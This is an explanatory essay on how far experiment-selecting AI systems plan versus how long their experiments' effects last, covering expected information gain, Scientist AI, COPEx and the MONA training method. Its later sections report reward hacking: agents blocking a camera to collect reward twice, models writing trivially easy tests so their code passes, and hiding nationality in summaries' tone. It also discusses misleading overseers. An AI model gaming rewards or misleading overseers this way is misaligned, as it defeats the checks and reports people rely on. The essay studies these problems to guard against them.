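# Planning horizon and consequence horizon in AI that selects experiments

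## How far a system plans and how far its effects reach

An experiment-selecting AI proposes or chooses which scientific experiment to run next, whether people or machines carry it out. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), a post by the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems coupled to automated laboratories that generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and repeat the cycle. Designers can limit how many experiments ahead such a system plans, but this does not control how long an experiment's effects last, and the two are easy to confuse.

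In an invented example, a research group has several competing theories of how pollution moves through an aquifer, a body of rock or sediment that holds groundwater, and can run one of three tests. Test A passes water through a column of sediment in a laboratory. It should yield 0.4 bits of information (one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question) and has no lasting effect. Test B puts a dye into the groundwater. It should yield 1.2 bits, the dye is gone in 30 days, and the chance of lasting harm is 1 in 10,000. Test C releases a microbe that sustains itself underground. It should yield 2.0 bits, with a 2 in 100 chance of lasting harm, which would show only after about five years.

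If the AI scores each test by its expected information gain, the average amount by which the test should reduce uncertainty about the theories, and treats each test as if it were the last, it picks C. The arithmetic is correct. The system's plans for the microbe end once the group has recorded the result, but the microbe stays in the aquifer, and its chance of causing lasting harm is two hundred times that of the dye.

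### Two horizons

A step is one experiment, from the choice to the recorded result. The planning horizon is the number of future steps whose results count in the score the system uses to compare its options. In the aquifer example it is one. A system with a short planning horizon can still run for a long time. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), for example, defines an agent that plans only N time steps ahead but acts forever. AI safety researchers often call an extremely short planning horizon myopia. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query and does not try to influence what comes later. This description covers only what the agent optimises for, and its output may still influence what comes later.

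The consequence horizon is a length of time. It needs two other terms. Tracked outcomes are the features of the world, such as water quality or species present, whose change people have decided to count. The baseline is the course of events without the experiment. The consequence horizon is then the time after which the tracked outcomes have, to within a set tolerance, the same distribution as in the baseline. In symbols, for an experiment *e*:

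$$H(e)=\min\{k\ge 0:\ D\big(P(Y_t\mid e),\,P(Y_t\mid \text{baseline})\big)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } t>k\}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the tracked outcomes *t* days after the experiment begins, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are; a natural choice is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If no *k* satisfies the condition, the horizon is infinite. This is a working definition, and a different *D* could be reasonable for other purposes.

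Applied to the aquifer with a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives test A a consequence horizon of zero, because the test never touches the groundwater. Test B has a horizon of 30 days, because after that the aquifer differs from the baseline only in the 1-in-10,000 case, and that gap of at most 0.0001 is below the tolerance. Test C's horizon depends on which outcomes are tracked. If they include which species are present, the microbe counts as a difference for as long as it survives, and the horizon is infinite if it never dies out.

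Suppose the list includes only water quality, and the microbe does not affect the water unless the harm occurs. The gap is zero for about five years, then climbs towards 0.02. If the horizon were defined as the first moment of agreement with the baseline, test C would have a horizon of zero. The condition "for every *t* > *k*" prevents this.

An annex to the European law on releasing genetically modified organisms, *Principles for the Environmental Risk Assessment* (2020), similarly separates immediate effects, which people observe during the release, from delayed effects, which may become apparent only after the release has ended. Assessors must also name the endpoints they care about, which correspond to tracked outcomes, and compare the modified organism with its unmodified parent. This comparison is narrower than one with no experiment at all, because it covers only what the modification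 adds and leaves out any harm the parent would also have done.

The tolerance deserves some suspicion, because whoever sets it decides which probabilities are small enough to ignore, and the formula does not include how bad the ignored event would be. If the tolerance is raised to 0.05 and only water quality is tracked, test C has a consequence horizon of zero, because its 2 in 100 chance of harm is below the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.00001, test B's horizon lasts as long as its unlikely harm would. The European annex forbids assessors to dismiss a potential adverse effect merely because it is unlikely, and a single tolerance on probability cannot satisfy that rule. The consequence horizon measures only duration, so rare, severe harms need a separate check.

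Work on AI agents often uses "horizon" in another sense. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, uses "long-horizon" for tasks that take many sequential decisions. Releasing a microbe is a very short task in that sense.

### Why the consequence horizon is not always infinite

An obvious objection is that every experiment, even the laboratory column, would have an infinite consequence horizon, which would make the idea useless. Every act shifts some particles, and the shifts compound, so the future is never again what it would have been.

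Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, accept the physical argument, so they don't compare worlds particle by particle. They group possible worlds by the values of chosen variables (such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange) and compare each group's probability if the AI is turned on with its probability if it never is. The definition above adapts this method by replacing the AI with the experiment. It also differs in the number of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions because they hope to detect a powerful AI reshaping the world, whereas tracked outcomes need only cover what people have decided to count.

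Armstrong and Levinstein also give a good example of why probabilities matter more than events. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, yet they do not count it as high impact, because many small things could have swung an election that close. Nobody could have predicted which candidate the apricots would favour, so serving them barely changed the odds.

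Weather works the same way. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* recounts that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked, in the title of a 1972 lecture, whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz proposed that, over the years, such tiny disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent and at most change the order in which they occur. On that view, the flap has no lasting effect on the number of tornadoes per decade.

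This answer makes the result depend on the list of tracked outcomes and on the knowledge behind the probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that when an AI predicts some variable badly, its estimates for that variable with and without its own activity will tend to be closer together. They consider this helpful because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones. But it can hide the risks of an experiment. A forecaster who did not know that the microbe could spoil the water would produce identical water-quality forecasts with and without it, and would sincerely report a consequence horizon of zero.

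A long consequence horizon doesn't count against an experiment. A trial that leads to a cure changes who is alive decades later. A microbe that broke down a pollutant and then stayed in the aquifer, doing nothing else, would have an infinite horizon, and the people who drink the water might welcome it. Armstrong and Levinstein spend part of their paper looking for ways to allow a chosen large effect while limiting all others. An effect can also last simply because nobody bothers to reverse it, which is much less serious than if nobody could reverse it without unacceptable expense or harm.

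### Four combinations

The planning horizon is measured in steps in a score and the consequence horizon in time in the world, so either can be long or short regardless of the other.

| | Effects fade soon | Effects last |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans one step ahead** | The laboratory column (test A), chosen for its own result | The microbe (test C), chosen for its own result |
| **Plans many steps ahead** | A chess program that searches many moves deep | A series of field releases planned over many seasons, each preparing the ground for the next |

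Long planning can be harmless. A chess program, for example, may examine enormous numbers of future positions, but the game changes nothing outside the board.

Conversational AI offers a present-day parallel, outside the laboratory, to short planning with lasting effects. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) describe how developers tune it on signals of immediate satisfaction, such as ratings of single conversations, while the people who use it may change over months or years. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual erosion of expertise. The parallel is loose because the short horizon belongs to the feedback used in training, not to a planner comparing options. The evidence is also about AI use in general and does not show that short-term ratings caused the erosion, and Denton and colleagues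 say that such training is not the only driver of the risks they list. The case supports only the claim that a system's effects can extend beyond the period over which anyone scored it.

### A design that proposes experiments without pursuing goals

Scientist AI is the best-known proposal for an AI that would suggest experiments without pursuing any goal through them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) offer it as an alternative to AI agents. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency requires a combination of intelligence, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to giving probabilities,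 and aims to remove goals altogether. In research, the system would propose informative experiments, humans would perform or simulate them, and the system would use the results to generate new theories. A separate check would screen out dangerous proposals.

A planning horizon of one experiment suits a system like this. Every query goes to a fresh instance with no memory of earlier queries, so the system carries no plan from one experiment to the next, and it is natural to judge each proposal by the information its own result would provide. A user could still ask for a ten-experiment programme in a single query, but Bengio and colleagues warn that requests for plans of action may bring back some of the risks of agency. They also list short-horizon planning among the ways to keep an AI agent from forming complex and dangerous plans. *MONA* (2025) proposes training agents with short-horizon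 optimisation and makes a similar argument about incentives, but it offers no guarantee.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans does not limit how long a microbe from one of its experiments survives. More generally, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a system that only answers questions affects the world, because its users act on the answers.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper on the same design, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish predicting the consequences of an action from choosing outputs to bring consequences about. They want a predictor that only predicts, so they forbid any training signal that rewards it for what its predictions cause. Such a predictor could forecast the state of an aquifer decades ahead without preferring any particular outcome. A system's forecasts can therefore reach far into the future while its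 planning horizon stays at one.

### Long-term care without long-term goals

People usually care about more of the future than a short planning horizon covers. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats this mismatch as a source of misalignment in its own right. In its model, agents act on a limited budget, and the length of their planning horizon can change their behaviour drastically. Agents with short horizons tend to seek risk, and in one example the agent keeps choosing the risky action until its horizon reaches a length somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. This suggests that a longer horizon can lead to safer choices, but it would not help in the aquifer example, because the score there counts only information, however many steps it covers.

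In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith points out that people often attach long-term conditions to short-term work. A company may use only short conversations to train a chatbot to be harmless, but it still wants the chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb that will not go off for ten years. Likewise, nobody would accept an AI that finished a short task in a way that poisoned the drinking water a century later.

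An AI whose work has long-term effects does not necessarily need long-term goals of its own. Carlsmith thinks that systems without such goals can do much useful research, including relatively short experiments, and that people may be able to prevent bad long-term outcomes by other means, such as reasoning for themselves about how a proposal would affect the future. The argument depends on the difference between producing a good plan and recognising one. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion. If its supervisors can tell which next steps lead towards making a billion dollars legally and ethically, the AI can best earn its reward by suggesting those steps, and the supervisors may reach a distant goal even though they could not have produced the plan themselves. Carlsmith thinks keeping the drinking water safe for another year is an easier goal,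 because far more possible futures satisfy it.

Carlsmith accepts that some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and the aquifer example is a fair test of that worry. The group can verify the 2.0 bits soon after the experiment, but the harm would take about five years to appear, so anyone rejecting the microbe in time would have to rely on a forecast.

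## How an AI chooses the next experiment

The bits in the aquifer example are predictions that a system has to compute before anyone runs a test. The usual method dates to 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed ranking experiments by how much their results are expected to reduce uncertainty. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measure to language models.

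Lindley measured uncertainty by entropy. If $p(\theta)$ is the probability that a system currently gives to theory $\theta$, the entropy is

$$H(\theta)=-\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

This is zero when one theory is certain, and 2 bits when four theories are equally likely. The expected information gain of an experiment *x* is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

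$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta\mid y,x)\big]=I(\theta;y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\left[\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta,x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here *y* is the result, not yet seen, and $H(\theta\mid y,x)$ is the entropy that would remain after seeing it. $\mathbb{E}_y$ is the average over the possible results, weighted by their predicted probabilities. $I$ is mutual information, the standard measure of how much learning one uncertain quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. In the last expression, $p(y\mid\theta,x)$ is the probability of the result if theory $\theta$ is right, $p(y\mid x)$ is its probability averaged over all the theories, and $\mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}$ averages over the theories and the results they predict.

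An experiment scores well when the theories make confident predictions that disagree. Tossing a coin has an uncertain result, but every theory of groundwater gives heads the same probability, so the ratio is always 1 and the gain is zero. If two theories are equally likely and a test points to the right one 85% of the time, the test is worth about 0.4 bits, the same as test A. Test C's 2.0 bits would be enough to settle which of four equally likely theories is right. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, point out that the gain is never negative on average. A single surprising result can still leave a group less certain than before.

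These probabilities all come from the system's own model, so a bad model gives bad scores. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed language models the results of published biology experiments one at a time and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their stated probabilities did not score significantly better than a constant answer of 50%. Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model to give better-calibrated probabilities and used it to choose experiments by expected information gain. The trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model, which was only prompted to choose. This result is a good reason to expect AI systems to keep using the formula, even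 where a language model could name an experiment that looks promising.

### One step or many

One-step selection computes the gain of each option and takes the largest. Multi-step selection also counts what later experiments could bring. Let *D* be the data so far, and let $V_n(D)$ be the most information the system can expect from *n* further experiments. A recursion due to the mathematician Richard Bellman then gives

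$$V_n(D)=\max_x\Big\{\mathrm{EIG}(x;D)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[V_{n-1}(D\cup\{(x,y)\})\big]\Big\},\qquad V_0=0$$

Here $D\cup\{(x,y)\}$ is the old data plus the new experiment and its result, and $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets the weight given to later gains. The planning horizon is *n*. Setting *n* to 1 removes the second term and leaves one-step selection.

Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, describe greedy selection as a truncation of the full problem and therefore suboptimal in general. Greedy selection ignores how the present experiment changes what later ones can achieve. Calibrating an instrument, for example, may provide no information about the theories and still improve every later measurement. The loss does not come from how information is measured, since Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian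 Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, prove that the gains from single experiments add up, on average, to the total gain over the whole series.

Shen and Huan measured how much is lost by planning only one step ahead, using simulations of a vehicle that searches for the source of a contaminant. In the first simulation, the source switches on only after the first of two measurements. The one-step policy gains nothing by moving, so it leaves the vehicle in the centre. The multi-step policy immediately sends it towards a corner, because the second measurement is most informative there and the vehicle cannot cover the distance in one move. After subtracting a penalty for movement, the multi-step policy scores 0.615 on average and the one-step policy 0.552. Two simulations with wind give 1.344 against 1.178 and 3.435 against 3.057, so the multi-step policy scores 11 to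 14% higher across the three. In a similar problem, Huan and Marzouk obtained 0.15 for the multi-step policy and 0.07 for the one-step policy, partly because the one-step policy sent the vehicle after the plume in one direction and then the other, and was penalised for both trips. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that language models, too, sometimes have to start with a design that has little immediate gain.

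People still use one-step selection, mostly because planning further ahead takes so much computation. With ten possible experiments and ten possible results for each, planning one step ahead means examining 100 combinations, and planning three steps ahead means examining a million. Each combination needs its own update of the probabilities.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a psychology system that chooses experiments in this one-step way. For each experiment, it builds a set of stimuli by repeatedly adding the one that most increases the set's expected gain. The system scores the set only on the coming experiment, so its planning horizon is one experiment, however many stimuli that experiment contains.

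Huan and Marzouk use the phrase "one-step lookahead" for a planner that searches one experiment deep and then adds a learned estimate of the value of everything afterwards. The phrase can mislead, because that estimate extends the planning horizon to the whole series. Anyone who wants to limit the planning horizon therefore has to check what the score contains, since a shallow search alone doesn't show that the horizon is short.

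### How Scientist AI would generate experiments

The aquifer group has three options, but most laboratories could run far more experiments than anyone can list. For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose a neural network that generates candidate experiments. It would learn from simulated results, roughly as follows:

1. An exploratory version of the generator proposes an experiment.
2. The system draws a theory relevant to that experiment, so that more probable theories come up more often.
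3. It draws a result, assuming that the theory is correct and that somebody has run the experiment.
4. It computes the logarithm of the ratio in the formula above, and a second network, the gain estimator, learns to predict this number from the description of the experiment.
5. The generator trains against the estimator until it produces experiments with a probability that rises with their gain.

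The ratio from a single draw is very noisy, but the average of its logarithm over all possible draws is exactly the expected information gain. The estimator receives neither the theory nor the result as input, so if it trains on squared error, the best it can do is predict that average. Once the estimator works, the generator can train without simulating many theories and results for every candidate. The generator's training method, GFlowNet, teaches a network to sample many good candidates instead of a single best one.

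The five steps don't include a check for danger. A separate guardrail checks proposals for that. Bengio and colleagues also want to stop the system from tampering with the sources of its information gain. They would exclude such tampering from the experiment's scope and have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about. These measures protect the measurement of information gain, but they don't protect the aquifer.

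Sampling makes the riskiest test less likely to be chosen. If the probability of each test is proportional to its gain, A is chosen 11% of the time (0.4 out of a total of 3.6), B 33% and C 56%. The chance of lasting harm from one choice falls from 2%, when the system always takes the maximum, to about 1.1%. This is a weak improvement, and a group that sampled this way at three separate sites would still have a 91% chance of releasing the microbe at least once.

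Bengio and colleagues do not commit to making the probability strictly proportional to the gain, but other rules of this type do not solve the problem. As long as the probability of choosing a test rises with its gain, C is the most likely of the three tests and is chosen more than a third of the time.

### Why stronger interventions tend to score higher

The microbe's high score may look like an accident of the invented numbers. To some extent it is, but there is a general tendency behind it, which a very simple model brings out. Let $\theta$ be a single unknown number, such as how strongly a pollutant reacts to an added chemical, and let *x* be the dose. The measured response is

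$$y=\theta x+\text{noise}$$

Suppose that $\theta$ and the noise both follow bell curves with a variance of 1. Huan and colleagues give the general formula for the variance that remains after a measurement, and in this case it comes to $1/(1+x^2)$. The entropy of a bell curve falls by half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which its variance shrinks, so

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=\tfrac12\log_2(1+x^2)$$

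The gain is 0.5 bits at *x* = 1, 1.66 bits at *x* = 3 and 3.33 bits at *x* = 10, because a larger dose produces a larger signal against the same noise. Returns diminish but never reach zero, and at high doses each doubling adds about one bit. If the score measures only information, the best dose is the highest one allowed.

Huan and Marzouk encountered this in a version of the same model in which *x* could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 3. An optimal policy that maximised information alone would always choose 3, so they added a penalty that moved the best answer away from the limit. They did this because an answer at the limit is too easy to find by luck, which makes it a poor test of a numerical method. They remark that there is nothing inherently wrong with such an answer, which is true in a simulation.

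The formula has no term for what the dose leaves behind. The gain depends only on $p(\theta)$, the current probabilities of the theories, and $p(y\mid\theta,x)$, each theory's predictions for the recorded result $y$. Two experiments with the same predictions for $y$ get the same score, even if the dose in one washes out by evening and the dose in the other stays in the ground for a century.

In many cases, a stronger intervention is not more informative. The most important case is saturation. If *x* is a dose of pesticide and *y* is whether the insect dies, every theory predicts that an enormous dose will kill the insect, so the gain drops to zero. The informative doses are the intermediate ones, where some theories predict death and others survival. A milder case is noise that grows with the signal, as it does for the sensor in Shen and Huan's simulations. In the linear model, if the noise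 had a standard deviation of 1 + *x*, the gain would still rise with the dose but would never reach half a bit. Many choices, such as where to put a sensor, have no natural strength.

A strong intervention also doesn't necessarily have a lasting effect. A strong pulse of dye might be very informative and still be gone in a month. In the aquifer example, the option that yields the most bits has the longest-lasting effect by design, but this might not hold for a real list of options. The most informative option is not necessarily the dangerous one, but if it were, the formula would not account for the danger.

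### Planning under constraints

*Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COPEx, a method that handles constraints and multi-step planning together. Besides the data, COPEx tracks a constraint state $z$, which can hold the previous experiment, the remaining budget or the condition of a physical system. The constraint state determines which experiments are allowed, and a fixed rule, $z_{t+1}=f(z_t,x_t)$, updates it after each experiment $x_t$.

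Two main kinds of constraint limit which experiment an AI can choose next. A transition constraint, $\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert\le\delta$, limits how much an experiment may differ from the one before, as when a mobile sensor can travel only so far between measurements. A budget constraint rules out any experiment that costs more than what remains of the budget after earlier experiments.

COPEx chooses an experiment by building a look-ahead tree with the next experiment at its root. One or two imagined results branch off the root, each with its own follow-up experiment, and so on down the tree. An optimiser adjusts all the experiments in the tree together to get the highest total gain that the constraints allow. COPEx then runs only the experiment at the root, records the real result and plans again. It uses a neural network trained in advance to update the probabilities at every branch, because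 updating them would otherwise be far too slow.

Guo and colleagues tested COPEx on a task from behavioural economics. The system must infer a person's preferences by asking them to compare baskets of goods, and a budget limits how much the baskets may change in total from one question to the next. The table gives the estimated information gained before the budget ran out. VPCE is an older method that plans one step ahead, while RL-BOED and ALINE use neural network policies trained beforehand. Guo and colleagues count only the steps after the next experiment, so their *H* = 1 is a planning horizon of two.

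| Method | Budget of 100 | Budget of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| COPEx, planning horizon 1 | 5.26 | 6.12 |
| COPEx, planning horizon 2 | **7.03** | **7.47** |
| COPEx, planning horizon 4 | 6.36 | 6.94 |
| RL-BOED | 4.93 | 4.98 |
| ALINE | 4.46 | 5.70 |
| VPCE | 2.18 | 2.54 |

Looking one experiment further ahead yields 34% more information with the smaller budget and 22% more with the larger one. Looking further still gives worse results. Guo and colleagues suspect that errors in the network's probabilities build up along the branches. To check this, they compared the network with a more exact calculation on another task, and the discrepancy grew from 0.42 at the root of the tree to 0.64 five levels down. Computing time also grows exponentially with the tree's depth. In other tests with a generous budget, planning one step ahead did about as well as planning several. Designers may therefore choose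 a short planning horizon for reasons unrelated to safety.

One of the test problems, "Hazard Center", is a map on which measurements cost about 21 times as much in the middle as far from it. COPEx divides the expected gain by one plus the weighted cost. In the run that Guo and colleagues illustrate, the system first reduces the uncertainty in the low-cost outer regions and then moves into the high-cost centre. This behaviour is sensible if the hazard only makes measurements more expensive, but it would be alarming if the hazard were something that nobody should touch.

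The same division could change the choice in the aquifer. If the dye had zero cost, the microbe would rank below it once the microbe's weighted cost exceeded two thirds. But someone would have to supply that cost, since the information formula can't be used to find it.

Guo and colleagues' constraints cover feasibility and cost. They mention safety as another type of constraint, with a separate literature that includes safe active learning. The constraint state could in principle include the aquifer's condition, but the rule *f* would then need to contain a forecast of the microbe's effect on the water over at least five years, which COPEx cannot produce. With only transition and budget constraints, the microbe would be admissible as long as the group could afford it and it did not differ too much from the previous test.

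## What limiting the planning horizon achieves

A system that plans one step ahead would release the microbe, but it has no reason to manoeuvre the aquifer group into approving later experiments. If the group refused to consider the microbe until an earlier test had reassured it, a system that plans two steps ahead would count part of the microbe's expected information in the first test's score. It could then prefer the test most likely to reassure the group, even if another test was more informative in itself.

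A one-step score has no term for later experiments. The system may still be able to predict how the group would react to each test, but the prediction doesn't affect its choice.

AI safety researchers mostly discuss this danger as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* distinguishes single-step reward hacking, in which one undesirable action receives a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps earn the reward only in combination. For example, a system might block a sensor and then do what the sensor would have caught. The multi-step form is harder for people to detect because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations that nobody knows how to judge.

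### How MONA changes the incentives

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed MONA as a training method against multi-step reward hacking. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In its ordinary form, reinforcement learning trains a system in state $s_i$ to choose the action

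$$a_i=\arg\max_a\Big\{r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big\}$$

Here *r* is the reward for one step, *T* is the last step, and $\gamma$ again sets the weight of later rewards. The sum gives the system a reason to invest in later rewards. MONA deletes it and adds a different term:

$$a_i=\arg\max_a\big\{r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big\}$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer, either a person or another AI model, who estimates how much the action improves future prospects. All the deliberate foresight now comes from the overseer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, who worked on the method, describe the result as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict. The approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences, since this would indirectly reintroduce the deleted sum.

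A theorem in *MONA* makes the change in incentives precise. A system has a control incentive on a variable if it could raise its score by controlling that variable directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this happens exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action, through the variable, to something that the score counts. The theorem compares two systems choosing an action $a_i$:

- An ordinary system has a control incentive on every state and reward from step *i* to step *T*.
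- A MONA system has one only on the current state $s_i$, the current reward $r^I_i$ and the current approval $r^A_i$.

In an ordinary system, for every later step *j*, the path $a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\dots\to s_j\to r_j$ ends in a reward that counts in the choice of $a_i$. Under MONA, all the arrows between states remain, because the action still affects the world, but $r_j$ no longer counts in that choice. No path through a later state therefore leads to anything the score includes.

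In the aquifer example, a system that scores only the information from the current test has no control incentive on the water's quality in five years, meaning that it gains nothing by either spoiling or protecting it.

The theorem leaves two problems. A MONA system still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by misleading a human rater about where the action will lead. And because the theorem is about incentives, it doesn't rule out harm that a system does without one. If the first step of a hack happens to score well on its own, the system may take it by accident and exploit the result later. *MONA* calls this much less dangerous than deliberate search. That seems right for elaborate hacks, where the first step usually looks odd or useless, but it's less reassuring about the microbe, which scores well on its own.

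### What the experiments found

In the first main experiment, test-driven development, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solves programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests that a correct program should pass, then writes the program. Another model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but it isn't told to check how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the program depends mainly on the share of the model's own tests that the program passes, and this reward counts ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

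Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all have the same answer, and then to write a program that passed them without solving the problem. The model received high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version received less measured reward and wrote better programs. Both versions were given rewards by the same rules at the same steps and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the earlier choice of tests. The comparison used ten random seeds.

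Easy tests are also correct, and MONA does not penalise them, so it is unclear why a model trained with MONA would avoid them. Filan asked Lindner about this in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner thought the rating model probably had a slight preference for more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, and the rater's slight preference may have led the model to write more thorough ones.

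The researchers varied the planning horizon, which they call the optimisation horizon, in a simple grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole on a four-by-four grid. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for each move. The game ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can collect the reward twice.

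When approval was accurate, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera more often. When the approval contained random errors, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some intermediate horizons still gave good results without this hack. In another version, blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes, and the more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before agents started hacking. Designers can rarely use this to choose a horizon, because they would need to know how complicated the hack is before anyone has found it.

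The researchers also started training from an agent that always hacked, and training with MONA removed the hacking. This is good evidence that the method works through incentives and does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the published contrast between the two methods using the result files that the original team released, without repeating the full training. The first two rows below come from those files. The third row comes from Heath's test of a less ideal kind of approval. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval.

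| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most of the learned-approval results also come from single runs. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

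All this evidence comes from small, artificial tasks. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but had not managed to, partly because language models were still poor at longer tasks when the project began. The experiments show convincingly that a short horizon can remove a known multi-step hack, but they do not show how much useful ability a realistic system would lose.

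### Objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that short-sighted, or myopic, training places a large burden on supervisors and has no clear safety benefit. If a system sends an email, ordinary training can wait for the reply and reward the system then, and the algorithm will work out which earlier action led to the reward. In myopic training, supervisors must evaluate the email at once. They would have to foresee every mechanism they wanted the system to learn, and might need to be more capable than the system itself.

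Carlsmith's distinction between producing a good plan and recognising one partly answers the objection. Lindner drew the same distinction for research proposals in the interview with Filan. *MONA* also proves that the trained system earns at least as much reward as an expert if the approval for each action equals the future reward the expert would obtain by taking over after it. The system can therefore surpass its supervisor, though it would probably miss strategies that its supervisor could not recognise as good. The objection is also weaker for slow effects such as the microbe's, because somebody has to forecast them under either kind of training.

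A more technical objection is that the line between myopic and ordinary training is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Take any approval function $M(s,a)$, which scores action *a* in state *s*, and define a reward that also depends on the next state $s'$:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

If a system maximises this reward over the long run, the value of its best continuation from $s'$ is $\max_{a'}M(s',a')$. The subtracted term cancels that value, so the total value of action $a$ is still $M(s,a)$. The far-sighted system and the myopic one therefore prefer the same actions. If approval depends on long-term consequences, both systems may need to reason about those consequences.

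The algebra is correct, but it does not show that the two methods are equally safe in practice, because nobody would write that reward. People usually write simple rewards, such as a point for every box in the hole, and a far-sighted system can exploit a small error in such a reward through a long chain of actions. Defenders of myopic training expect small errors in approval to do less damage, because each action has to look good to the overseer when the system takes it. This is plausible, but it depends on how the overseer judges actions.

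*MONA* strengthens Ngo's point with evidence that short-sighted optimisation protects against hacks only if the approval does not reward them. If the approval equals the highest future reward that any strategy could earn, MONA finds a strategy that is optimal under the ordinary objective. When that objective has a loophole, the optimal strategy uses it. In an experiment with loan applications, a model summarises each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decides from the summary alone. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this when a rater judged the summaries, but the hidden signal returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries.

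Ngo also argues that a myopic system could manipulate its supervisor. Filan gave Lindner the example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time, while a supervisor judges each paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. If the imagined book contains pro-AI propaganda, and the supervisor finds the book persuasive or expects it to sell, the supervisor will approve of the first paragraph for setting it up. Lindner accepted that such a strategy could score best under MONA, but thought an AI was unlikely to learn it in training, because the early steps of a hack usually look strange to people and get less approval than ordinary good work.

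Filan replied with the example of an AI that makes chemicals. One of them is slightly intoxicating, and the overseer foresees rating it highly but doesn't notice that the intoxication is why. Approving it on that basis would push the AI towards stronger intoxicants in small steps. Lindner conceded that MONA would fail in this case. The danger comes from an overseer who foresees the high score but not the bad way of getting it. An overseer who foresees neither would have no reason to approve the first step, and one who foresees both would reject it. Lindner considers the dangerous combination unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, but more likely when approval comes from a prediction market, where some traders may spot the hack and bet on the high score.

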